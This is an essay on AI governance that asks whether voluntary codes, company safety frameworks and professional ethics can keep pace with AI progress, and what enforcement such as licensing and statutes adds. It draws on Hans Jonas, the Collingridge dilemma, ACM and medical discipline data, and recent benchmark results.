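# Can Technology Ethics Govern Rapid AI Progress? What Voluntary Codes of Conduct Achieve and What Enforcement Adds

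## Technology ethics and the kinds of code that apply to AI

Technology ethics is the study of how people should develop and use technology, and the principles and practices they draw from that study. For artificial intelligence, a practical question is whether rules that developers set for themselves can govern a technology that changes within months. The best-known code of ethics in computing went unrevised from 1992 to 2018, a period that covers most of the history of the World Wide Web.

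A code of conduct is a written statement of how members of a profession, company or industry are to behave. Some codes only describe good behaviour. Others are attempts at self-binding, which means deliberately limiting one's own later choices in order to keep to a present intention despite temptation or pressure. For example, a company might publish a promise not to release an AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Its managers expect that they will someday want to release early, and they want the promise to make that harder. Whether it does depends on what happens to them if they break it.

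Enforcement has two conditions. Someone other than whoever made the promise must detect the breach, and a consequence must follow that the promise-maker cannot waive. A company that investigates itself and decides its own penalty meets neither condition. A newspaper that exposes a broken promise meets the first, but the consequence depends on whether customers, staff or investors care enough to act, which nobody can count on in advance.

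### Five kinds of instrument

General principles are the loosest rules that AI developers have. For example, researchers drew up the 23 short Asilomar AI Principles around a 2017 conference in California. One of them is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Professional codes are narrower because an association writes them for its own members. The two most important in computing are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

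A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from those models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A joint pledge is a voluntary commitment that several companies make together, often at a government's invitation, such as the 2026 White House commitment. A developer can decline any of the five kinds of code except a statute, such as California's SB 53.

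| Kind | Example | Who writes it | Whom it covers | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Asilomar AI Principles | Researchers, institutes or governments | Anyone who chooses to sign | Nobody in particular | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Professional code | ACM and IEEE codes | A professional association | Mainly its members | An ethics committee, usually after a complaint | Anything from a letter to expulsion |
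| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | That company | Mostly the company itself | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity |
| Joint pledge | 2026 White House commitment | Companies, often with a government | The companies that sign | Usually no body with power to inspect | Mostly loss of reputation |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | A legislature | Every developer that meets the legal definition | A public authority | Legal penalties |

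Professional codes are voluntary in that nobody has to join the association, but they have some enforcement because other people hear complaints against a member, and the member cannot cancel a sanction. What the codes require and how much a sanction can take away therefore both matter.

The ACM code (ACM, 2018) calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing risks in machine learning systems. If a system's future risks cannot be predicted reliably, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system. A professional who sees signs of danger has a duty to report them, and may need to blow the whistle if managers do nothing. Under the shorter IEEE code, members agree to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, to disclose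 promptly anything that might endanger it, and to improve public understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems".

Read literally, the ACM code's rule on unpredictable risk would apply to nearly every frontier model. But the code does not define "frequent" reassessment, and it states that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so two conscientious engineers could read the same rule and disagree about whether to release a model.

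Under the procedures ACM had in place in August 2022, a complaint against a member went to the chair of the association's Committee on Professional Ethics, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair could drop it, offer the member a way to put things right, or open an inquiry that the association would try to finish within six months. If the chair found a breach and the member contested the remedy, ACM's governing council usually heard the case, and three-quarters of all council members had to agree before a sanction took effect. Sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM venues. The president decided appeals at the time, but an ACM Appeals Committee now decides them.

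Some of those penalties would hurt an academic computer scientist, whose career depends on publishing, but they would hurt an engineer at an AI company much less. The procedures also apply only to members of the association and its special interest groups. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* put the membership at nearly 100,000 people in 190 countries when the new code came out. A company cannot be the subject of a member complaint. The chair and the chief executive may also decline any complaint at their discretion, for instance if another institution has a more substantial interest or a court case is under way. A serious dispute over an AI company's product would probably fit one of those descriptions.

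In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the 2018 revision of the ACM's code, said the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "it didn't happen a lot." He described the main response to a violation as a conversation, and hoped the code would become part of the industry's "ethical ambience". Outsiders cannot easily check how often the ACM disciplines members, because it keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. Communications of the ACM, the association's own magazine, has acknowledged that some people want the ACM to be more forthcoming about the violations it finds.

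The IEEE has similar powers, up to termination of membership, and sometimes announces its sanctions. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) reported a five-year suspension of a senior member for breaching the part of the code on fair treatment, harassment and injury to others. Because the case concerned how the member had treated other people, it is little evidence of how the IEEE would handle a dangerous product.

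### What a licence adds

Medicine also has loosely worded codes. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them in *Get to know Good medical practice 2024* that its standards "aren't a set of rules" and that they should apply them with judgement. According to the GMC's *The development of Good medical practice*, it acts only in the few cases where an investigation suggests that a doctor may be unfit to practise, so that patients could come to harm or the public could lose trust in the profession. A code can still be enforced even if its wording is vague. Unlike software engineers, doctors have a register behind their code, and a doctor whom a tribunal strikes off it loses the right to practise.

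Few UK doctors are struck off the medical register and lose the right to practise. The General Medical Council reports that it assessed 13,465 concerns in 2025 and closed 12,146 of them because they did not meet the threshold for a full investigation. Its case examiners considered 679 cases that year and sent 184 to an independent tribunal. Tribunals suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48, or roughly one in 8,600 of the 410,566 on the register.

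California's doctors lose their licences more often. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) counted 38 revocations and 88 surrenders in the year to June 2025 among about 155,000 licences in effect, or around one in 1,200. Enforcement accounted for about 77 percent of the board's spending. The law requires hospitals, insurers and others to report certain disciplinary actions and malpractice settlements, so the board does not rely only on patients to learn of problems. These mandatory reports led to 727 of the year's 9,707 complaints.

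These counts do not prove that licensing makes doctors behave better. A low number of revocations could mean that the threat deters misconduct, that few doctors would have misbehaved anyway, or that the regulator misses most misconduct. The system may also catch some kinds of misconduct better than others. More than 90 percent of the British tribunal cases involved misconduct (such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct), criminal convictions, or both, which are easier to judge than a difficult technical decision. But in California, gross negligence or incompetence accounted for 136 of the board's 364 disciplinary outcomes, so regulators can judge the quality of expert work, at least in a field with long-settled standards of care.

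Engineering boards in American states hold similar powers. Under the State of Oklahoma's *Section 475.19. Allegations of violations*, a licensed engineer under investigation must hand over whatever the board asks for within thirty days, unless the two sides agree on a later date. The board can fine the engineer, or restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. Continuing to practise without a licence is a misdemeanor. The ACM has no legal power to make an AI company answer questions; its committee can only invite people to talk.

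Most software and AI work needs no licence, and the one serious American attempt to license software engineers drew only 81 candidates over five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) recounts that several professional bodies, including the IEEE's American arm, developed the licensing exam, which first ran in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs the exams, decided to stop offering it after April 2019. Turnout was probably low because employers did not ask for the qualification and the law seldom required it. Even in the older branches of engineering, the licence requirement has large gaps. The Illinois engineering statute, in a copy distributed by the course provider DiscountPDH, appears to exempt employees of industrial, manufacturing and telecommunications businesses, and a rule with the same exemption might well not cover the staff of an AI company.

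A member expelled from the ACM can keep working in the field, and their employer may never hear of the expulsion.

A profession can also punish its members without formal licensing. In the Stanford HAI interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the philosopher Rob Reich pointed to gene editing, where scientists agreed on a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When one researcher edited embryos anyway, colleagues withdrew their invitations and journals refused the work. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had suffered the same for building a harmful model, and called the field's professional norms immature next to those of medicine. The comparison is fair but limited, because by Reich's own account the moratorium did not stop the experiment, and it was the Chinese government that imprisoned the researcher.

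### Three effects a code can have

A code of ethics can take little away from those who break it, but professional associations have other reasons to write one. According to Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, codes traditionally helped to establish an occupation as a profession and to regulate its members, which helped convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. The 2018 ACM code had wider aims. It was meant to guide practitioners, serve as a basis for remedies when someone violates it, and tell the public what to expect. A code can easily achieve one of these aims without the others.

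The most modest effect of a code is to guide people who already want to act well. One of the fictional case studies that ACM published with its code of ethics concerns Quinn, a medical researcher who has built a tool that links three sets of anonymised data. Quinn finds a bug and proposes releasing the source code so that others can look for more, but the release might let strangers identify the patients. The analysis cites the principles on harm and privacy, and suggests going back to the ethics board and perhaps sharing the source code only on request. A code of ethics that reliably gave such guidance would be worth having even if no committee enforced it.

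Constraint is different because it has to work on someone who does not want to comply. Another case study involves Rogue Services, a web host that shelters criminal software and refuses every request to stop. The code cannot persuade Rogue, and the case study instead considers whether security experts may attack its network. It also notes that a stronger legal framework in the host country would have given them better options. The real incident behind the story ended in 2008 when the company that connected a host called McColo to the internet cut it off, which worked regardless of McColo's opinion of professional ethics.

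Outsiders can also use a code to judge a company's conduct. Once a company has published what it will do, journalists, customers and legislators can compare that with what it does, even if the company wrote the code mainly to look good. How useful this comparison is depends on how specific the promise is and whether anyone outside can observe the conduct. A code can also mislead outsiders, as Enron's would have misled anyone who took it as evidence about the company. The University of Oxford, in its material on codes of ethics for AI, cites the energy company as one whose inspiring code of ethics did nothing to prevent its collapse through mismanagement. The same material warns that people inside an organisation may become complacent because they feel the ethics has been done, and that staff may follow the letter of a code and do no more.

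Reich objects to company codes mostly because they leave bad practice at other companies untouched, so they "don't amount to much" unless they spread across the industry. This objection seems right for dangers that any capable developer could create. It is less convincing for harms that come from one company's own product, such as careless handling of its users' data, because good conduct by that company helps those users whatever its rivals do.

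How to read evidence about a code depends on whether the evidence concerns guidance, constraint or information for outsiders. An experiment in which developers read a code and then make decisions mainly tests guidance. Even if it finds no effect, the same code might still change behaviour once a regulator could fine people for ignoring it. Evidence about constraint has to come from cases where keeping a promise came to conflict with a company's interests. Scores for the completeness or clarity of a company's published policy measure the information it gives outsiders, and a company could earn a high score without changing anything it does.

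## Is technology ethics a form of moral self-restraint?

Many codes of conduct rest on the idea that people who can build something dangerous should sometimes choose not to. The best-known defender of this idea is the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993). His book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), called for an ethics that would put "voluntary reins" on technological power before it became a disaster for humanity. Jonas was thinking mainly of environmental damage and attempts to re-engineer human beings, but his argument does not depend on any particular technology.

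### Jonas's argument for holding back

The argument starts from a claim about earlier moral thought in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), an essay that Jonas later worked into the book's first chapter. Traditional ethics, he argues, dealt with people who were alive at the same time and usually near one another, as in "Love thy neighbor." People believed they could plough the earth and fish the sea forever without harming either. Acting well took no scientific knowledge, and nobody held a person responsible for the remote effects of a well-meant act.

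Jonas argued that modern technology ended that situation. Its effects reach distant places and later generations, and some are irreversible. They also accumulate, so people face circumstances that their predecessors did not and cannot rely on past experience. Anyone with such power therefore has a duty to find out what its effects will be. But they can never fully meet that duty, because the ability to predict consequences lags behind the ability to produce them.

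Jonas argued that when people cannot know where their actions will lead, and the results could be extreme, their ignorance is itself a reason for "responsible restraint". He considered restraint second best to wisdom, but he did not think people had enough wisdom.

In the book, Jonas also argued that when a prophecy of doom conflicts with a prophecy of bliss, the prophecy of doom should have priority, a rule that Dinneen (2014) quotes and discusses in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. He gave two reasons, that the stakes are large and that the predictions are weak. In his view, people may gamble with many things, but never with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". He also thought that fear could teach people what they value, since they recognise what they do not want sooner than what they do. Few people naturally fear for those who are not yet born, so Jonas made it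 a duty to imagine the harm and to let the thought of it affect them.

Jonas worded his imperative in four ways. The plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". The fullest positive version requires people to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's test, which is whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction. Wanting a good life now at the expense of later generations involves no contradiction, so Kant's test cannot rule it out. Jonas looked for another foundation in metaphysics but had trouble finding it, and wrote in the 1972 essay, "And here is where I get stuck". In an endnote to the book, he conceded that one of his basic axioms relies on a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. This difficulty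 may not matter much in practice, because most people already agree that humanity should continue.

The rule about forecasts is more open to dispute, partly because many predictions of disaster have not come true. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's reply that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. That is fair to the prophets, but it makes their record hard to judge, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same ten years later.

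Restraint also requires power. In a passage from the book, excerpted in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, Jonas says that responsibility arises when someone has another person's welfare in their care, because control over it brings an obligation towards it. A company that cannot afford the chips to train a large AI model shows no restraint by not training one. A company that is unable to stop cannot show restraint either, and Jonas sometimes wrote as if nobody could stop, describing people as "almost compelled" to use their new powers. The French thinker Jacques Ellul went further. According to Rognon (2024), he held that technique, his word for the whole system of technical methods, grows by itself without decisive human intervention. If that were literally true, there would be little point in asking engineers to hold back.

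### Design, benefits and power

Jonas asked whether people should use a power at all, but much of technology ethics is about how to build a thing well. Value-sensitive design, which came out of information systems research in the 1980s, starts from the observation that any technology makes some values easier to realise and others harder. Designers name the values at stake, work out what each means in the case at hand, and turn them into requirements. In a hospital booking system, for example, respect for privacy might mean that receptionists can see the time of an appointment but not the diagnosis. Responsible innovation is a related approach in which researchers try to foresee a technology's effects, and involve the people it will affect, while the design can still change. The designers of the booking system are trying to make a better system, which is not self-restraint in any interesting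 sense.

Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, considers value-sensitive design a promising way to make such choices explicit. She thinks it does less well at justifying them, since critics can always ask why the designers consulted these people and chose these values. It also leaves out the decision whether to pursue a business model at all. Senior managers usually make that decision, while the development team has some freedom over how to build the product, so a team could apply the method carefully to a product that should not have been built.

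Others object that choosing not to build a technology can also do harm. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas describes longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. They were among the first to warn that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they have generally held that people should eventually develop it because, if safe, it could bring wealth and scientific progress and perhaps help humanity survive other catastrophes.

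Jonas replied to the argument from progress that only preventing the greatest evil, and never pursuing the greatest good, could justify risking everything that other people have. He thought the great ventures of technology fail this test because they aim to improve on what people have already achieved.

But an AI developer could claim to be preventing the greatest evil, for instance by saying that the world needs advanced AI to stop a future pandemic. Each side would then have a prophecy of doom, and a rule that favours such prophecies could not decide between them. Somebody would have to compare the two forecasts on their merits, and Jonas thought people were bad at that kind of prediction.

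His rule also gives little help when the stakes are smaller. One of his own examples was research to slow or stop ageing. He reasoned that if people no longer died, they would have to stop having children, and there would be no more young people. He said he was neither predicting nor judging this. But a patient who is ill now also has a claim, and an imperative about the permanence of humanity doesn't help us decide how much that claim should count. Most decisions about AI products are more like the patient's case than the end of humanity, and a delay may mean that some people go without help.

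In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) rejects individual conscience as the starting point and argues that the important ethical questions about AI are political, such as whether a society wants to allow certain companies to build a technology that affects everyone. In this view, a critic should ask who gains power from the technology, whom it exploits and who gets a hearing. Mühlhoff wants to align the companies with human values rather than their AI systems, and says this means regulating the companies. It seems to follow that a company that announces how far it will restrain itself has already made a decision that belonged to the public.

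This account explains why self-restraint can look like arrogance. It is less helpful with dangers that do not depend on who profits. A system that nobody knows how to control is dangerous in a public university as well as in a private company, and the university's engineers also need a reason to stop.

### Objections to the idea of self-restraint

Self-restraint assumes a single agent who can choose to hold back, but AI is developed by rival companies in several countries, and one that stops alone may only lose the market to the others. Jonas saw part of this problem. He wrote that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer", and Theis (2019) lists competition and the wish for domination among the causes of technology's momentum. But as the chapter *Responsibility* points out, little in Jonas's work is fundamentally social. His work is therefore a poor source for explaining how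 competitors might come to stop together.

Jonas can reply that he addressed the imperative mainly to "public policy rather than private conduct", so the self in self-restraint is a political community that binds its own members. That works fairly well within one country, but the difficulty returns between countries because governments also compete.

Another objection is that the company exercising restraint may not be the one at risk. A dieter who gives up cake gets the health benefit, but when an AI company delays a model, its shareholders lose money, while the people it spares may be strangers or not yet born. Jonas said that fear "can do the job" for dangers close enough to hit the people who cause them, but that it fails for distant ones. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote, and by the time future generations can complain, the culprits will be gone.

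For this reason, Jonas treated restraint as a duty to others and not as prudence. Moser, in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, reads him as reversing the old relationship in which subjects had to justify themselves to the powerful. In Jonas's theory, the powerful have to answer to the vulnerable, and their responsibility grows with their power. The theory establishes to whom the powerful owe this duty, but they still decide for themselves whether they have met it.

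Company codes often have the same defect. Alpsancar cites a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, which found that prominent AI ethics statements described all of humanity as affected by AI but only experts as fit to act on it. Alpsancar would give people a say in the design decisions that affect them, and open high-risk uses to public scrutiny and later reassessment. This would help people alive now, who can object, sue or vote, but someone else would still have to speak for future generations.

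Critics often accuse companies of using ethics to keep lawmakers away, a practice called "ethics washing". In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) argue that the real purpose of corporate ethics boards and guidelines is political, and that the boards succeed if they prevent regulation or narrow its scope. They add that ethical debate can distract the public from policy questions. In their example, people discussed whom a self-driving car should hit in an imaginary emergency when they could have asked why Uber was allowed to test poorly developed cars on public roads.

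Some evidence supports the charge. Alpsancar reports that, according to research by Metcalf, Moss and boyd on ethics work in Silicon Valley, companies hire ethics staff mainly to avoid something worse, such as a bad reputation or tougher regulation. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. Critics complain that it draws attention away from how Meta designs the algorithms that choose what users see. Google dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after setting it up, after staff and the public criticized its membership and remit. This shows how easily a company can abolish its own board, but it is weaker evidence of why Google created one.

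Delacroix and Wagner note that both Facebook and Microsoft have called for more regulation. These calls are weak evidence of sincerity, since a company can favour regulation in general and oppose every actual bill. Because outsiders can seldom prove a company's motives, it would be more informative to ask whether the company would support a law that made its own published promises binding.

Alpsancar's account answers part of the charge by explaining, without assuming bad faith, why self-regulation disappoints. She divides self-regulation into writing rules, following them in design, and checking compliance. Nobody has settled who may write a code for AI or what should happen to those who ignore it. Designers work for companies that value speed and profit, and companies set up the boards meant to check them. Even well-meaning people would struggle under these conditions, and the remedy is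 to build better institutions around the codes. She also grants that companies can change their own rules faster than a legislature can change the law, so a code can be useful while there is no statute.

But a code adopted sincerely might delay a law as effectively as one adopted cynically, because legislators may hold off if they believe an industry has its risks under control, whether or not the industry believes it too.

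Delacroix and Wagner also want to keep ethics, which they describe as the law's "critical best friend". They think people should use it to keep questioning the rules that legislators make. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation developed together. They also examine a Quebec bill that would have made computing part of engineering and required its practitioners to hold engineering licences.

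### Technologies that people chose not to build

Maas has collected many examples of technologies that people abandoned, which are hard to reconcile with Ellul's idea that technology grows by itself. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built.

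Conscience alone seems to explain few of these decisions. Nuclear-powered aircraft failed because of their cost as well as their risks. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. This was a kind of restraint in AI, but Maas does not suggest that anyone at DARPA was worried about the machines. Conflicts of interest among the French elite ended the country's work on hovertrains.

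In other cases, governments imposed the restraint. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, and Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for about 250 years. English investors and inventors left the mechanised sawmill alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. This is only one old case, but it suggests that expecting enforcement can restrain people even when no law exists.

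Maas finds a few cases in which real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure appears to have been decisive. These factors mix conscience with compulsion. A government may honour a treaty because it gave its word or because it fears how other governments would respond to a breach, and the surviving records often don't show which.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been. Weapons that nobody built get less attention than those that were built, and later observers tend to assume that they would never have worked. This is a good reason to doubt that technology is unstoppable, but the survey can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it has no matching list of technologies that people thought too dangerous and built anyway.

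The lesson for AI is also limited because most of the weapons and other projects that Maas lists belonged to a government, which could cancel them by ending their funding. Maas names several conditions that seem to have helped, including a long development path without profitable products, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI has these features only weakly or not at all. Companies can sell each model while developing the next, and no single owner can end the research. The gene-splicing research that scientists partly paused in the 1970s had no single owner either, but the scientists were not selling the results.

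### Where self-restraint falls short

Describing technology ethics as self-restraint is right in one respect that critics of the description sometimes miss. Even when a law limits a technology, somebody has to decide not to do what they could do. Legislators who pass such a law give up some of the growth or military advantage the technology might have brought their country, so they need reasons to hold back just as engineers do. Jonas supplies such reasons, at least for dangers that could end or permanently damage human life.

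Describing technology ethics as moral self-restraint leaves out much of the field. It offers little insight into how to design a product that people should have, or into who loses out when that product arrives late. It also leaves open who has the right to decide and what happens to a company that declines to restrain itself.

In the book's political chapters, Jonas himself considered whether a benign tyranny, and even mass deception, might be necessary to make people consume less. Dinneen defends him against the charge of authoritarianism by reading these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing before they were forced to. Even on that generous reading, Jonas expected compulsion if voluntary restraint failed. A democracy can use a milder form of compulsion than the one he feared, by passing a law that binds companies whether or not they would have held back on their own.

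## Whether ethics frameworks can keep up with the speed of AI

Jonas thought that people's power to change the world had outgrown their ability to foresee the results. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge treated a similar worry as a practical problem of timing. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are and still be able to change the technology, but Collingridge argued that people often lack one or the other. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to say what should change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his description of the later stage, when the harm is apparent but "control has become costly and slow".

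Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could have changed its design fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, too much else depended on cars as they were. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, since people who profit from a successful technology will fight to keep it unchanged.

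Writers often discuss this dilemma together with the pacing problem, as *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) does. The pacing problem is that rules change more slowly than the things they govern. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, gives the example of privacy rules. Legislators write them for a technology as it exists at one moment, and the technology then changes until the rules no longer fit. Ethics has the same problem, and can turn into "empty platitudes" when its practitioners don't know the relevant facts. In the foreword, Peter French notes that nobody can work out the greatest good for the greatest number without knowing how many people a technology will affect, or how.

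A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, but rule-makers would still have to work out what the rules should say, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### How disabling the dilemma has been

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed risky technologies better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Even for nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the worst case, the article projects about zero radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, although the evacuation around Fukushima killed roughly fifty people. Chernobyl was far worse, with about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer.

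Engineers achieved the better results without knowing every way a reactor might fail. They built in several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to the next. It helped that there were few reactors, that competent organisations ran them, and that hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

Control has also worked when a new technology did harm in a familiar way. A new factory process, for example, may release a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades. Control is harder when the risks depend on how people choose to use a technology, or when nobody can define the technology well. The article classes artificial intelligence as one of these poorly defined technologies. A rule for such a technology may cover too much or too little, or developers may escape it through a series of small changes.

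AI has some of the helpful features too. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disease made with a chatbot's help would spread like any other disease. But AI lacks the general agreement that made strict control of reactors possible. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework, it wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had gained little traction in the US federal government.

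### A comparison in dates

ACM (2018) reported that the first revision of its code since 1992 had taken about two years. *Making a Positive Impact*, the Communications of the ACM article that published the first draft, reported that the ethics committee expected to issue two more drafts at six-month intervals before recommending a final text.

AI models can change a great deal in six months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar puzzle games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). That summer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. At the start of September, OpenAI's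 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The rise from 0.50% took less time than the ACM had allowed between two drafts. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, though not on the standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's designers say they expected even a model that solved the games to need many more moves than a person. With an adapter suited to OpenAI's models, Astra instead used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

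This comparison is a little unfair to the ACM. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not treat a high score as proof of general intelligence. A higher score also does not make any clause of the ACM's code false. A duty to avoid harm would not go out of date between drafts, as a list of what AI systems can and cannot do might.

### Whether developers understand their own models

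A professional code assumes that the profession understands its field well enough to control it. Engineers can disclose only the risks they can identify, and they can stay within their competence only if they know where it ends. No profession meets this standard completely. But if progress outpaces the profession's understanding, members may follow the code conscientiously and still be unable to explain to the public what they have built.

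Anthropic describes a similar problem with biological risk. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that a given model's risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. To learn more, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, which involves physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

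Even a late result can give a company good reason to add safeguards, though it can seldom justify removing them. If a study finds that last year's model gave a novice substantial help with a dangerous procedure, this year's more capable model can probably do so too, unless its developer has added better safeguards. If the study finds that last year's model gave no real help, that is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

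### What medicine has and AI lacks

AI ethics has problems besides slow revision. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles or values for AI. Many had adopted principles similar to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

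Doctors may disagree about treatment, but they share a duty to the patient that the law backs. An AI developer at a private company has no equivalent of the patient, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Ethical decisions therefore become a contest between public and commercial interests rather than the more cooperative effort they are in medicine.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do good. Later codes gave more weight to patients' own choices. Scandals led to some of the most important rules, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on people. Software developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable body of cases.

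Mittelstadt's third difference between medicine and AI is in their methods for putting principles into practice. Hospitals use ethics committees and local policies to turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. An AI team that promises to be "fair" must choose one of several reasonable meanings of fairness, turn it into requirements, and build something that meets them. Agreeing on the principle does not justify any of these choices.

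The last difference is accountability. Patients can sue for malpractice, and doctors can lose their licences, whereas most AI developers have no licence. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems such as facial recognition for the police.

Accountability has probably changed most since 2019. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms unlikely in the near term, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. These rules apply to companies and don't create a profession whose members owe a duty to the public.

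Methods have improved in a few areas. Anthropic, for example, turned a general aim of preventing catastrophic misuse into a specific standard for chemical and biological weapons, and then into software that checks users' requests and the model's answers. It activated these safeguards in May 2025. Mittelstadt found this sort of translation missing, although it is easier when nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm, and developers have no similar agreement about what makes a hiring system fair.

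Professional norms have changed less. Within months of Anthropic's first framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, so some common expectations exist. But a few years of company policy are a weak substitute for medicine's long history of professional norms. The companies' aims have hardly changed, since they still compete for customers and investors.

Most of Mittelstadt's argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Even if progress stopped, developers would still have no equivalent of a patient to whom they owe a duty, and they still wouldn't need a licence. Speed matters most to the point that AI development lacks medicine's long professional history. Medicine can build on old lessons partly because the human body stays the same, but lessons from an AI system that could only answer questions may be of limited use for one that can run code and act by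 itself.

### Principles, conditional promises and quick revision

Defenders of ethics frameworks can reply that general principles age slowly. In 1992, the ACM replaced rules about specific technologies with broad principles to keep its code from going out of date. When the ACM later revised the code, its ethics committee admitted that the old version "has not completely kept pace", and some of the more specific material had dated badly. Two clauses on intellectual property, for instance, listed patents, copyright and trade secrets but did not mention open-source software. The committee also proposed a new clause on computer systems that become part of society's infrastructure. But the duty to report signs of danger appears in much the same terms in the first draft and the finished code.

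Ethical principles do last, but partly because they leave the difficult decisions to whoever applies them. In AI, that person usually works for the company that wants to release the product.

If-then commitments are meant to be more definite. A company promises to apply a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated capability. It does not have to predict when that will happen, which avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma. The company also makes the promise before the model has customers who would object to a delay.

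The company still has to recognise when a model has the capability. Anthropic found that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that a model could approach a threshold without anyone being sure whether it had crossed it. In such cases Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Even a numerical threshold may leave it unclear whether a company's promise applies. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 54.8% at high effort, so the promise would apply at high effort but not at medium. With the adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored above 96% at every setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump in an earlier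 model. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but a test of dangerous abilities could have the same weakness. The company would have to specify which setup counts, and users may still find a more effective one after the model's release.

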